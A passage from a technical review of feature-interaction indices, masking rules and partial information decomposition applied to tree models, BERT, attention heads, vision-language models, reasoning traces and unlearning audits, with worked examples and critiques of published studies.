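Tsai and colleagues compare indices on a family business with eleven members, each of whom can run a wind turbine that earns 3. Building x turbines costs x + 2 ln(x + 1), so each additional turbine is cheaper than the last. A single member pays nothing, however, because the family already owns one turbine. One member therefore earns 3, and a group of s ≥ 2 members earns 2s − 2 ln(s + 1). (The printed formula has the opposite sign before the logarithm, but the published scores match this version.)

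Costs fall as the group grows, so we would expect members to help each other. The derivative of a pair is indeed positive in every context except the empty one, where the free turbine makes it −4.2. The table also gives k-SII and the earnings each explanation predicts for five members, who actually earn 6.4.

| Order-2 scores | Each member | Each pair | Predicted earnings of five |
|---|---|---|---|
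| Faith-Shap | 1.20 | 0.07 | 6.7 |
| k-SII | 2.14 | −0.12 | 9.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 3 | −0.29 | 12.1 |

Tsai and colleagues write that only the two Banzhaf-type indices detect the positive interaction, but their table gives +0.07 for Faith-Shap, and recalculation confirms it. The negative scores come entirely from the free turbine. If a lone member paid the usual cost, every derivative and every pair score would be positive. k-SII and Shapley-Taylor average the derivatives correctly, but their signs are misleading about how members of a larger group affect each other.

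The indices agree much better on real text. Tsai and colleagues explained a BERT language model that judges film reviews from their first two sentences. The features were words, the maximum order was 2, and each explanation used 4,000 masked versions of a review. For five reviews, they list the 15 strongest scores from each method. Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor rank the same pair first in all five, such as "never" and "forgot" or "blown" and "away", and the Shapley interaction index ranks that pair first in four. Every pair that appears in more than one list has the same sign in each. The lists leave out weaker pairs, which may differ more.

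Some of the remaining disagreement is probably estimation error. Tsai and colleagues report two Faith-Shap scores for "only" and "good" in the same review, −0.375 and −0.243. The other two indices give −0.450 and −0.280, so two estimates of one index differ about as much as different indices do. The review in which the Shapley interaction index has a different strongest pair is 29 words long. In a separate test on 15-word reviews, estimating this index took over four times as many model calls as estimating Faith-Shap to the same accuracy.

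Integrated Hessians, a method that uses the model's second derivatives, disagrees far more. In each review, its strongest score is for a word paired with itself or for punctuation. It scores the pair "never" and "this" at +0.82, while Shapley-Taylor scores it at −0.16. Integrated Hessians measures how the model responds to gradual changes in the words' numerical representations rather than to the deletion of words.

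Even with v fixed, a word's score can change sign from one method to another. Fumagalli and colleagues explained another sentiment model's prediction for "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The pure effect of "but" is negative, while its Shapley value and full effect are positive. The signs differ because "but" has strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable", as the k-SII scores show. Both signs are correct, since the word lowers the predicted sentiment by itself but raises it in this sentence.

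The choice between pure and full effects also changes global importance. In Fumagalli and colleagues' boosted-tree model of California house prices, median income explains almost none of the variance as a pure effect but a large part as a full effect. Someone who saw only the pure effects might drop median income from the model, although much of its influence comes from interactions with latitude and longitude.

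Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, measured these differences with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. At a τ of 0.5, two methods put three quarters of all feature pairs in the same order. The models were random forests that predicted wine quality from 11 features and medical insurance charges from eight, with 50 test inputs each. LIME, the last method in the table, fits a simple linear model to the predictions around an input.

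| Compared with SHAP values | Wine quality | Insurance charges |
|---|---|---|
| Pure effects | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Full effects | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.70 |

A common test of faithfulness replaces the highest-ranked features with values from other data points and measures how much the prediction changes. On the wine data, the predicted probability changed by an average of 0.155 for SHAP, 0.148 for LIME, 0.146 for full effects and 0.145 for pure effects, compared with 0.097 for a random ranking. On the insurance data, full effects did slightly better than SHAP. The test shows that all four rankings contain useful information, but the differences are too small to show which is best. The methods mostly agree on the top features, which have the greatest effect on the result.

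### Known interactions

Rank correlations cannot show which method is right, so Oh also used functions with known interactions among eight features. The functions included products of two or three features, an XOR and an interaction that occurs only when another feature is high. Oh fitted three types of models to noisy data from each function and explained 20 inputs per model in five repetitions. For a function with k interacting pairs, Oh scored each method by the share of those pairs among the k it ranked strongest. Oh's own method measures a pair's interaction by the dual coefficient with marginal masking, which is the derivative of the pair with all other features present.

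| Model explained | k-SII | TreeSHAP interactions | Dual coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Boosted trees | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Neural network | 0.95 | – | 0.86 |

When the methods explain the true function, they find almost every interacting pair. Most of the errors on fitted models must therefore come from sampling noise or from small interactions that the models learned by mistake, so a pair counted as an error may accurately describe the fitted model. When the scores were averaged over inputs, all three methods ranked the true pairs first for every function and model.

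The H-statistic, an older measure from functional ANOVA, found all the true pairs in the random forests, but only 54% in the boosted trees and 15% in the neural networks. It divides the variance of a pair's interaction term by the variance of the pair's joint effect, which probably explains the misses. Two irrelevant features have almost no joint effect, so a tiny learned interaction can make up most of it and give the pair a high score.

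Oh also explained the same random forest repeatedly with different background data, the sample that supplies values for masked features. Between runs, the k-SII rankings of feature pairs had an average τ of 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the dual coefficient. k-SII used 100 background rows and the dual coefficient used 200, which may explain part of the gap. When two methods differ by this much, we should first check how much each varies between runs.

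Finding the right pair still leaves open how its features interact. Suppose two features are each equally likely to be high or low. In an OR function with both features high, either is sufficient. In an AND function with the first feature high and the second low, the second prevents the first from having any effect. With marginal masking, the pair scores are

$$\text{OR: } 1-1-1+0.75=-0.25,\qquad \text{AND: } 0-0.5-0+0.25=-0.25.$$

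Oh calls the first case redundant and the second gated. The two value functions differ, unlike those of the copy and shared-bit systems, so v is enough to tell the cases apart. In the OR case both features have a dividend of +0.25. In the AND case the first feature has +0.25 and the second −0.25.

On fitted models, rules that used only a feature's own score and its pair score never distinguished redundant from gated features, and were right about half the time across all types of interaction. Adding the sign of the partner's score raised their accuracy to between 91% and 94%. Oh's taxonomy was 86% to 88% accurate without requiring the partner to be identified. It compares a feature's pure effect with its full effect and checks whether the remaining features can produce a similar effect. A similar rule applied to k-SII scores was 88% to 91% accurate, so the improvement comes from using several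 scores together rather than from a better interaction index.

### Changing the masking rule

Fumagalli and colleagues tested all three masking rules on the function

$$F=2x_1+2x_2+2x_3+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3.$$

The data also contained a fourth feature that the function does not use. All four features were Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair had the same correlation, set to 0, 0.5 or 0.9. A linear model that included the correct products was fitted to the data, and its prediction at (1,1,1,1) was explained. With uncorrelated features, the masking rules agree.

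The table lists the exact effects for x₁, x₃ and the unused x₄, in that order, calculated from the function at a correlation of 0.9. The values for x₂ are the same as those for x₁.

| Masking | Pure effects | Shapley values | Full effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline at the mean | 2, 2, 0 | 2.83, 2.33, 0 | 4, 3, 0 |
| Marginal | 2, 2.9, 0 | 2.38, 2.33, 0 | 4, 3, 0 |
| Conditional | 6.5, 6.5, 6.37 | 1.81, 1.79, 1.68 | 0.14, 0.11, 0 |

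The effect of x₁ ranges from 0.14 to 6.5 for the same function and input. With conditional masking, x₄ alone is almost as informative as x₁ because it predicts all the other features. Once the other three are known, x₁ adds almost nothing. This reverses the pattern under the other masking rules, where the full effect of x₁ is twice its pure effect.

All of these numbers are calculated correctly. The 6.37 for x₄ measures how informative the feature is about the output, not whether the model uses it. Among the conditional scores, only the full effect is zero for the unused x₄, and it is also close to zero for x₁.

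Exact conditional distributions are unknown for real data, so Oh approximated them for random forests on six datasets. To mask a feature, Oh drew replacement values from the training rows most similar to the input on the two features most correlated with the masked one. The resulting rankings of full effects had a τ of 0.80 to 0.82 with the marginal-masking rankings for insurance charges, but only 0.47 to 0.58 for California house prices, where latitude and longitude are strongly correlated. Drawing from the 200 most similar rows instead of the 20 most similar usually brought the rankings closer to the marginal ones, so part of the measured disagreement depends on how the analyst approximates the conditional distribution.

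In one of Oh's synthetic tests, a feature from the interacting pair had a correlation of 0.8 with a feature outside the pair that affected the output separately. Conditional sampling found the true pair for every input when applied to the true function, but for only 79% to 84% of inputs when applied to the fitted models, where Oh reports that marginal sampling was more accurate. The perfect score on the true function suggests that these failures are errors and don't come from conditional sampling measuring a different quantity.

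Correlated features can also receive different scores because the model uses them differently. When one feature was nearly a copy of another, boosted trees relied mainly on one of them, and Oh's method labeled the other inactive for 72% of inputs. That label is accurate for the model, but it doesn't mean the inactive feature contains no information about the target.

### Averaging over regions of the data

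In the insurance model, smoking increases the predicted charges by an amount that depends on body-mass index (BMI). On average, interactions add about $7,200 to the effect of smoking for smokers with a BMI of 30 or more and subtract about $8,800 for those below 30. An average over all smokers would hide this difference.

GRANITE therefore looks for regions in which different explanations agree. In its illustrative example, the function is

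$$f=3x_1x_2+x_3+2x_4,$$

where x₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and x₁ has mean 0. With marginal masking, the pure effect of x₁ is zero because positive and negative slopes cancel, while its full effect is 3x₁x₂. After splitting the data by x₂, both effects are 3x₁ in one region and −3x₁ in the other.

The same approach can reduce disagreement between masking rules. In the example, x₃ is also −1 or 1, and x₄ is Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean equal to x₃. Marginal masking gives x₄ a pure effect of 2x₄. Conditional masking adds the expected value of x₃ given x₄, which is tanh(x₄), so at x₄ = 1 the effect is 2.76 instead of 2. Splitting by x₃ fixes its value, so the two masking rules then agree.

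Herbinger, Wright and colleagues tested whether such methods find the correct regions. Their earlier method, GADGET, repeatedly splits the data so that, within each region, a feature's effects on individual predictions differ as little as possible from its average effect. It works with partial dependence (the pure effect with marginal masking), SHAP values or accumulated local effects. In the first test, the slope of x₁ was 3 when x₃ was positive and −3 otherwise, so the correct split was on x₃.

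At correlations of up to 0.7 between x₁ and x₃, all three versions chose x₃ first in each of 30 repetitions. At 0.9, with a neural network, the version using accumulated local effects still did so every time, the SHAP version in 97% of repetitions, and the partial dependence version in only 70%. The network was still accurate on test data, and the wrong splits came from evaluating it at unrealistic combinations of x₁ and x₃. With a regression model that had the correct terms, the partial dependence version chose x₃ first in 97% of repetitions, because that model's predictions are sensible even at such combinations.

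A second test used five independent features. The slope of x₁ depended on up to three other features at once, and the correct result was five regions. The table shows the results for boosted trees. In it, "deeper split" means a correct second-level split.

| Effects used | Repetitions with deeper splits | Median number of regions |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 90% | 5 |
| Accumulated local effects | 93% | 7 |
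| SHAP, recalculated after each split | 87% | 5 |
| SHAP, calculated once | 10% | 2 |

When SHAP values were computed only once, GADGET usually missed the higher-order interactions because each feature receives just a share of them. That share is a third for a three-way term, and GADGET squares differences, so the term counts a ninth as much as it does with partial dependence. Recalculating the SHAP values after the first split raises the share to a half, because the three-way term becomes a two-way term within each region. Missing these regions is an error when judged against the known function, even though the original SHAP values were correct.

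Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues applied GRANITE to hourly bike rental data with ten features. They trained boosted trees, neural networks and random forests, learned the regions from the training data and measured disagreement on test data. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained, as a range over the three models.

| Explanations compared | One split | Two levels | Three levels |
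|---|---|---|---|
| Full and pure effects on predictions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Full and pure effects on model loss | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Conditional and marginal masking, predictions | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Conditional and marginal masking, model loss | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

Three levels give at most eight regions. GRANITE optimized the regions separately for each comparison, so the table does not show that one set of eight regions removes all the disagreements.

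The percentages can also fall when there are no distinct regions to find. Suppose the model is x₁x₂, with independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The difference between the full and pure effects of either feature is (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the features' averages in the region. Its mean square is the product of the two variances. Halving either feature's range divides that feature's variance by four, so 25% of the squared disagreement remains after one level of splits, about 6% after two and less than 2% after three. But the model's slope in x₁ still changes continuously with x₂ in every region. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that smoothly changing effects may require many regions.

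The particular splits are better evidence. For boosted trees, GRANITE separated working days, which showed rush-hour peaks, from days off, which showed afternoon peaks. When GRANITE was set to reduce only interactions of more than two features, it split on the working-day feature alone and left the interaction between hour and temperature as a plottable pair effect. GADGET, using accumulated local effects, had found the same split in a random forest trained on bike-rental data with somewhat different features. That single split removed 88% of the variation in the effects of hour and working day.

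## Interactions among attention heads, layers and modalities

Most of the methods above explain a model through its input features. The same formulas apply to parts inside the model, such as attention heads and layers, and to modalities, which are kinds of input such as images and text. Attention heads are the units in each layer that collect information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words).

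### Ablation and recorded activity

Analysts commonly define a value function v(S) for a set S of internal components in one of two ways. In an ablation, they switch off the components outside S, for example by setting their outputs to zero, and v(S) is the model's resulting output. Or they record the components while the model runs normally, and v(S) is the information that the activity of S gives about some target. Ablation measures causal effects, while recorded activity shows which components share information.

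The two can differ completely. The table gives the pair's dividend in two toy networks, each with two components that output h₁ and h₂. The values in the ablation column are for h₁ = h₂ = 1.

| Network | Recorded activity | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| The output is h₁h₂; h₁ is always 1 and h₂ is a fair bit | 0 | +1 |
| The output is h₁; h₁ and h₂ are always the same fair bit | −1 | 0 |

In the first network, h₁ never varies, so recording it gives no information, but switching it off makes the output zero. In the second, h₂ duplicates the information in h₁, but the network doesn't use h₂.

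### A synergistic core in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) used both approaches in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They studied attention heads in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and experts (subnetworks that each process only some of the tokens) in DeepSeek V2 Lite. The prompts covered six kinds of task, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue. The model generated 100 tokens for each prompt, and at every token the researchers recorded the length of each head's output vector.

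The study then treated every pair of heads as a two-part system, with the two heads' activity at one token as the sources and their activity at the next token as the targets. It uses two of the 16 atoms of integrated information decomposition. Persistent synergy is information that only the two heads together contain, at both tokens. Persistent redundancy is information that each head contains separately, at both tokens. The calculation does not use the text that the model writes.

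Averaging over all pairs gives each head one synergy value and one redundancy value. The researchers ranked the heads by each value and subtracted one rank from the other. Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic and those in the early and late layers the most redundant, and DeepSeek's experts showed the same pattern. In Pythia-1B, a model with published training checkpoints, the pattern was absent at the start of training and formed gradually. Luppi and colleagues had earlier found a similar arrangement in the human brain, with redundancy in sensory and motor areas and synergy in the areas between them.

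The rank difference averages zero over all heads in any network. A high value therefore means that a head is more synergistic than the others, not that its synergy exceeds its redundancy.

The result may also depend on the redundancy measure. Suppose two heads never interact, and each is on or off at random and keeps its state at the next token. Their joint future is then a copy of their present states, so MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy between the present states about the joint future, as in the two-bit copy. It also gives 1 bit between the future states about the joint present. The persistent synergy here is the sum of these two redundancies, so MMI assigns it 2 bits, which is all the information in the system. I_min gives the same result, while a measure that satisfies independent identity gives 0 bits.

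Heads whose activity is steady and unrelated to that of other heads would thus rank as highly synergistic. The middle layers may contain heads that integrate information or heads that work independently. Repeating the analysis with a different kind of measure could distinguish these possibilities, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report results for only one measure. Their methods section identifies it as I_min, while a later paper that shares one author identifies it as MMI.

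### What the ablations and training runs add

In the first ablation test, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off more and more heads, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The change was larger than when they removed heads in random order. In a second test, they added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and gave the models problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Noise in the most synergistic heads lowered accuracy the most, and noise in the most redundant heads lowered it the least. The two tests gave consistent results, which makes the causal result more convincing than the information measurements alone.

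This shows that the heads matter, but not that they interact. If two heads form an AND, removing both does no more harm than removing one, whereas if their effects are separate, the harm adds up. Removing heads in growing groups doesn't distinguish these cases, so a set of important heads with additive effects would also pass the test. A pair's dividend would distinguish the two cases and requires only four runs. The comparison also drew its random heads from the whole model, whereas the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers. Comparing them with random heads from the same layers would show whether synergy predicts importance better than depth does.

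In the training experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the researchers updated only the more synergistic half of the heads, the more redundant half or a random half, with five runs each. In reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. Its lead over the random half was about 1.4 times the spread between runs, and its lead over the redundant half was about 5 times the spread. With five runs per group, 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, so the evidence for an advantage over random heads is weaker than for an advantage over redundant heads.

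In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates written solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that this kind of training encourages memorization, which can happen anywhere in the network. That may be right, but the two experiments also used different training data, which could explain the different results.

### Images and text

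When a model answers a question about a picture, the interaction between image and text is easier to interpret than the interaction between two attention heads. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, measured the image-text interaction in 26 models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, using four multiple-choice datasets. Their decomposition uses the BROJA redundancy measure, with the image and the text as sources and the model's prediction, correct or not, as the target. Each source is represented by an average of the model's internal vectors for it.

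Xiu and colleagues record the model's predictions from text and image together, but use ablation to get its predictions from each alone. For text alone, they replace the image vectors with noise that has the same mean and variance, and for images alone, they do the same to the text vectors. The three sets of predictions therefore need not come from a single joint distribution. In such a distribution, adding the image never reduces the information about the prediction, but a model can be more confident without the image than with it.

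One example suggests that this affects the results. Gemma3-4B answered correctly when shown a map of Massachusetts, although it strongly favored Vermont from the text alone. The decomposition gave high unique information from language and no synergy. In this setup, unique information from language can reflect a confident guess from the text that is no longer the model's answer once the image is included.

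Redundancy and the unique information of images were small throughout, so Xiu and colleagues focused on synergy and the unique information of language. The table shows how strongly each correlated with accuracy across the 26 models. It also includes the dividend of the image-language pair, which is synergy minus redundancy.

| Dataset | Synergy | Unique to language | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general reasoning) | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
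| POPE (hallucinated objects) | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.70 |
| Reefknot (hallucinated relations) | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| PMC-VQA (medical images) | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Xiu and colleagues conclude that the first two datasets depend on combining image and text, while the other two depend more on knowledge stored in the language part. The dividend predicts accuracy about as well as synergy does, and better on the medical images. The dividend needs no redundancy measure, so this finding would hold if a different measure were used, but it also shows that the full decomposition added little here.

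As a check, Xiu and colleagues removed the images and recorded how much accuracy fell. The drop correlated with synergy at 0.81 on MMBench, 0.74 on POPE, and 0.46 and 0.40 on the other two datasets. This support is weaker than it seems, because synergy plus the image's unique information equals the information lost when only the text remains. The image's unique information is small, so the synergy estimate already measures roughly how much the prediction depends on the image.

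The researchers also tracked synergy across layers and during training. In most of the models they could analyze, it emerged in the middle to late layers, often fell again and then jumped at the last layer. In LLaVA-1.5 it stayed low while the model learned to align image and text vectors, and rose when the model was trained to follow instructions about images. The late jump is compatible with the core in the middle layers of language models, because synergy is measured here with the answer as the target, whereas the core was found using the heads' own next state.

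### A dividend for reducing hallucination

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *INTER*, study the same interaction with Harsanyi dividends. Their players are the image and the prompt, and the value is the model's logit for a candidate token, the score from which it computes the token's probability. To remove the image they substitute random noise, and to remove the prompt they use an empty text. With L for the logit, the dividend is

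$$m=\bigl[L(\text{image, prompt})-L(\text{prompt})\bigr]-\bigl[L(\text{image})-L(\text{none})\bigr],$$

the image's effect on a token when the model has the prompt, minus its effect when it does not.

The INTER method adds this dividend to the logits while the model writes. The new score is

$$2L(\text{image, prompt})-L(\text{image})-L(\text{prompt})+L(\text{none}),$$

which favors tokens that image and prompt support together. The method makes the change only where the dividend varies strongly across the vocabulary, because Dong and colleagues found that such variation tends to mark content words rather than connecting words.

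The dividend's average absolute value ranged from 0.06 to 2.10 across four models and two datasets, which Dong and colleagues take as evidence that the models use interactions. But almost any set of numbers, including noise, has a positive average absolute value. The size of a logit is also arbitrary, since adding the same constant to every token's logit in one of the four runs changes no probability but shifts every dividend by that constant. This shift doesn't change the variance across the vocabulary or the effect on the new probabilities, so the method is sounder than the comparison of average sizes.

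INTER's improvement depends mainly on the decoding strategy, which is how the model chooses each token. On POPE questions about everyday photographs, INTER raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 79.7 to 85.7 with ordinary random sampling. With beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences, the score rose only from 84.9 to 85.5. Results were mixed in some settings. For InstructBLIP's long captions with OPERA, an existing method for reducing hallucination, the sentence-level hallucination rate fell from 48.7 to 42.2, but the benchmark's other hallucination rate rose from 13.5 to 18.8. The researchers tested several decoding strategies, model sizes and thresholds. Replacing the image with noise and the prompt with empty text is only one way to remove them, and a blurred image or a neutral question would give different dividends.

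### Repetition in written reasoning

Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, use PID to find repetitive steps in a model's written reasoning. The sources are the current step and all the earlier steps, and the target is the final answer. They score each step by

$$\text{Red}-\eta\,\max(\text{Un},\text{Syn}),$$

where Un is the unique information of the current step and η is a constant of at least 1. A positive score marks the step as repetitive. The redundancy measure is again BROJA.

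A single solution is not enough to estimate probabilities, so a language model rewrites each problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers. A separate text encoder turns the steps and answers into vectors, which are sorted into ten clusters. The method therefore analyzes the text a model writes, not its internal activity.

On PRMBench, a dataset with human-readable labels for redundant steps, the method was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for a measure of text similarity and 48.4% for a measure of information gain. Chance accuracy is 50%, so the task is hard and the improvement is useful but modest. Estimation error may be one reason the improvement isn't larger. The earlier steps, the current step and the answer are each grouped into ten clusters, which gives 1,000 possible combinations but only 50 samples to estimate them from. Even if a step and the answer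 were unrelated and all clusters were equally common, the mutual information estimated from 50 samples would be about 1.2 bits instead of zero.

Halder and colleagues tested 10, 15 and 20 clusters on one problem for which they had 1,000 samples. They correctly report that redundancy remained the largest part in the repetitive steps. But the sign of the score can change with the number of clusters. With η = 1.25, the value they use for this problem, the fifth step scores 0.628 − 1.25 · 0.382 = 0.15 with 10 clusters and 0.699 − 1.25 · 0.565 = −0.01 with 20.

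A different redundancy measure could also change the labels, because the score depends on unique information. If a step exactly repeats earlier ones, its unique information and synergy are zero in every non-negative PID, so the choice of measure matters only when the repetition is partial.

The number of repetitive steps in a solution had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.95 with its length for three models on grade-school problems, and of 0.75 to 0.89 on competition problems. Part of this correlation is expected, because a longer solution usually has more steps to count. Fine-tuning a model on solutions with fewer repetitive steps led to shorter answers than fine-tuning on solutions with more, with similar accuracy. But choosing the shorter solutions for training might work as well without any decomposition.

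### Information that remains after unlearning

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, use partial information decomposition to test how well unlearning methods remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model. The sources are a text's representations in the model before and after unlearning, and the target is whether the text belongs to the data to be forgotten. They call the redundant information "residual knowledge", because both models contain it, and the information unique to the original model "unlearned knowledge".

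Redundancy is estimated by training two simple classifiers, one on each model's representations, to predict the target while penalizing disagreement between their predictions. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors. Forget quality, the usual test, compares the model's outputs with those of a model that never saw the data.

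| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

A model retrained without the data had only 0.002 bits of residual knowledge, which shows that the classifiers don't simply recognize the topic of the texts. Residual knowledge also correlated with the success of fine-tuning attacks that make models reveal the forgotten data. The correlation was 0.60 to 0.71 for three model families, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for an existing test.

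The sums in the last column should all be the same, because unlearned plus residual knowledge should equal the information in the original model, but they range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. The individual amounts are therefore unreliable, though the ranking of the methods may well be right, since the unlearned and residual columns give the same order.

The definition of redundancy matters even more. If it requires the two classifiers to agree on every input, small differences between the models can hide shared information. Suppose the models resemble the two noisy sensors that read the same bit, each wrong 10% of the time. BROJA and MMI count all the information in each reading as redundant. Under the agreement requirement, the redundancy is 0, because the readings sometimes differ and classifiers that always agree would have to ignore them. An unlearning method that only added noise could therefore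 look successful by this measure. Measuring only the information left in the unlearned model avoids this problem, because that is ordinary mutual information and requires no PID.

Goel and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound and argue that this suits an audit, because a high value proves that information remains. A lower bound near zero cannot certify successful unlearning, although they suggest it could. They leave comparison with other estimators to future work.

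### Which choices the researchers tested

| Study | Sources or players | Target or output | Redundancy measure or masking | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Two heads or experts | The same two at the next token | I_min or MMI | Type of component, model family, type of damage |
| Xiu and colleagues | Image and text | The model's prediction | BROJA, noise for the missing modality | Averaging of vectors, confidence threshold |
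| Dong and colleagues | Image and prompt | A token's logit | Noise image, empty prompt | Decoding strategy, threshold, model size |
| Halder and colleagues | Earlier steps and current step | Final answer | BROJA | Number of clusters |
| Goel and colleagues | Original and unlearned model | Membership in the forgotten data | Agreement of two classifiers | Model family and size |

The four PID studies each report results for a single redundancy measure, and they do not all use the same one. Their synergy values are therefore not directly comparable, as the two-bit copy example showed.

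### Should claims of emergence rest on PID?

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) hope that PID can provide such a common scale. Researchers speak of emergence or synergy when a model's components, a team of AI agents, or a person and an AI achieve more together than they would separately. Riedl and Rosas argue that these claims are too vague to compare or refute. They propose calling a system's behavior emergent only if its parts have synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. One of their main examples is the study of the synergistic core, of which Rosas is also an author.

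The proposal is useful because it requires researchers to name the parts and the target, and because it separates cooperation from agreement, which a single measure of dependence would mix. It also leads to predictions, for example about networks that memorize their training data long before they suddenly learn to generalize. Riedl and Rosas predict that redundancy dominates during memorization and gives way to synergy when generalization begins.

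They also respond to the objection that PID is too demanding to compute by welcoming simpler measures, as long as researchers interpret them in PID's terms. Some people doubt that attention heads, agents and human teams have anything in common, and they reply that the success or failure of the theory's predictions will settle the question. They concede that the theory does not determine the parts, target, time scale or redundancy measure, and ask researchers to justify these choices and test alternatives.

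That concession is larger than it looks. One of their tests for emergence takes two parts' present states as sources and their joint future as the target, and looks for positive synergy. The two heads that never interact and only keep their own states pass this test under MMI, with 1 bit of synergy, and fail it under BROJA. Another test needs no redundancy measure. It takes a property V of the whole system and asks whether V predicts its own future better than the parts do:

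$$\Psi=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}),$$

where X_k is the state of part k. If V is the pair of the two heads' states, Ψ = 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. If V is whether the states differ, Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, because neither head alone predicts this property. The same two heads, which have no influence on each other, are emergent or not depending on V.

Repeating an analysis with another measure is a useful check only if the measures can give different results. Riedl and Rosas cite experiments in which ten language-model agents proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, knowing only whether the last total was too high or too low. The groups showed significant synergy under both MMI and I_min. But these two measures also give the same result for the two-bit copy, so BROJA would have been a harder test.

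The criterion is also very easy to meet if any positive synergy is enough. The "only if" in the definition makes synergy necessary, but Riedl and Rosas treat it as sufficient when they discuss people working with AI. By that standard, an XOR gate is emergent. They also count it as synergy when an AI prompts people to use knowledge they already had, because that knowledge was missing from the answers people gave alone. If we took people's knowledge as the source instead of their answers, the same information could be unique to them, and the team might not count as emergent.
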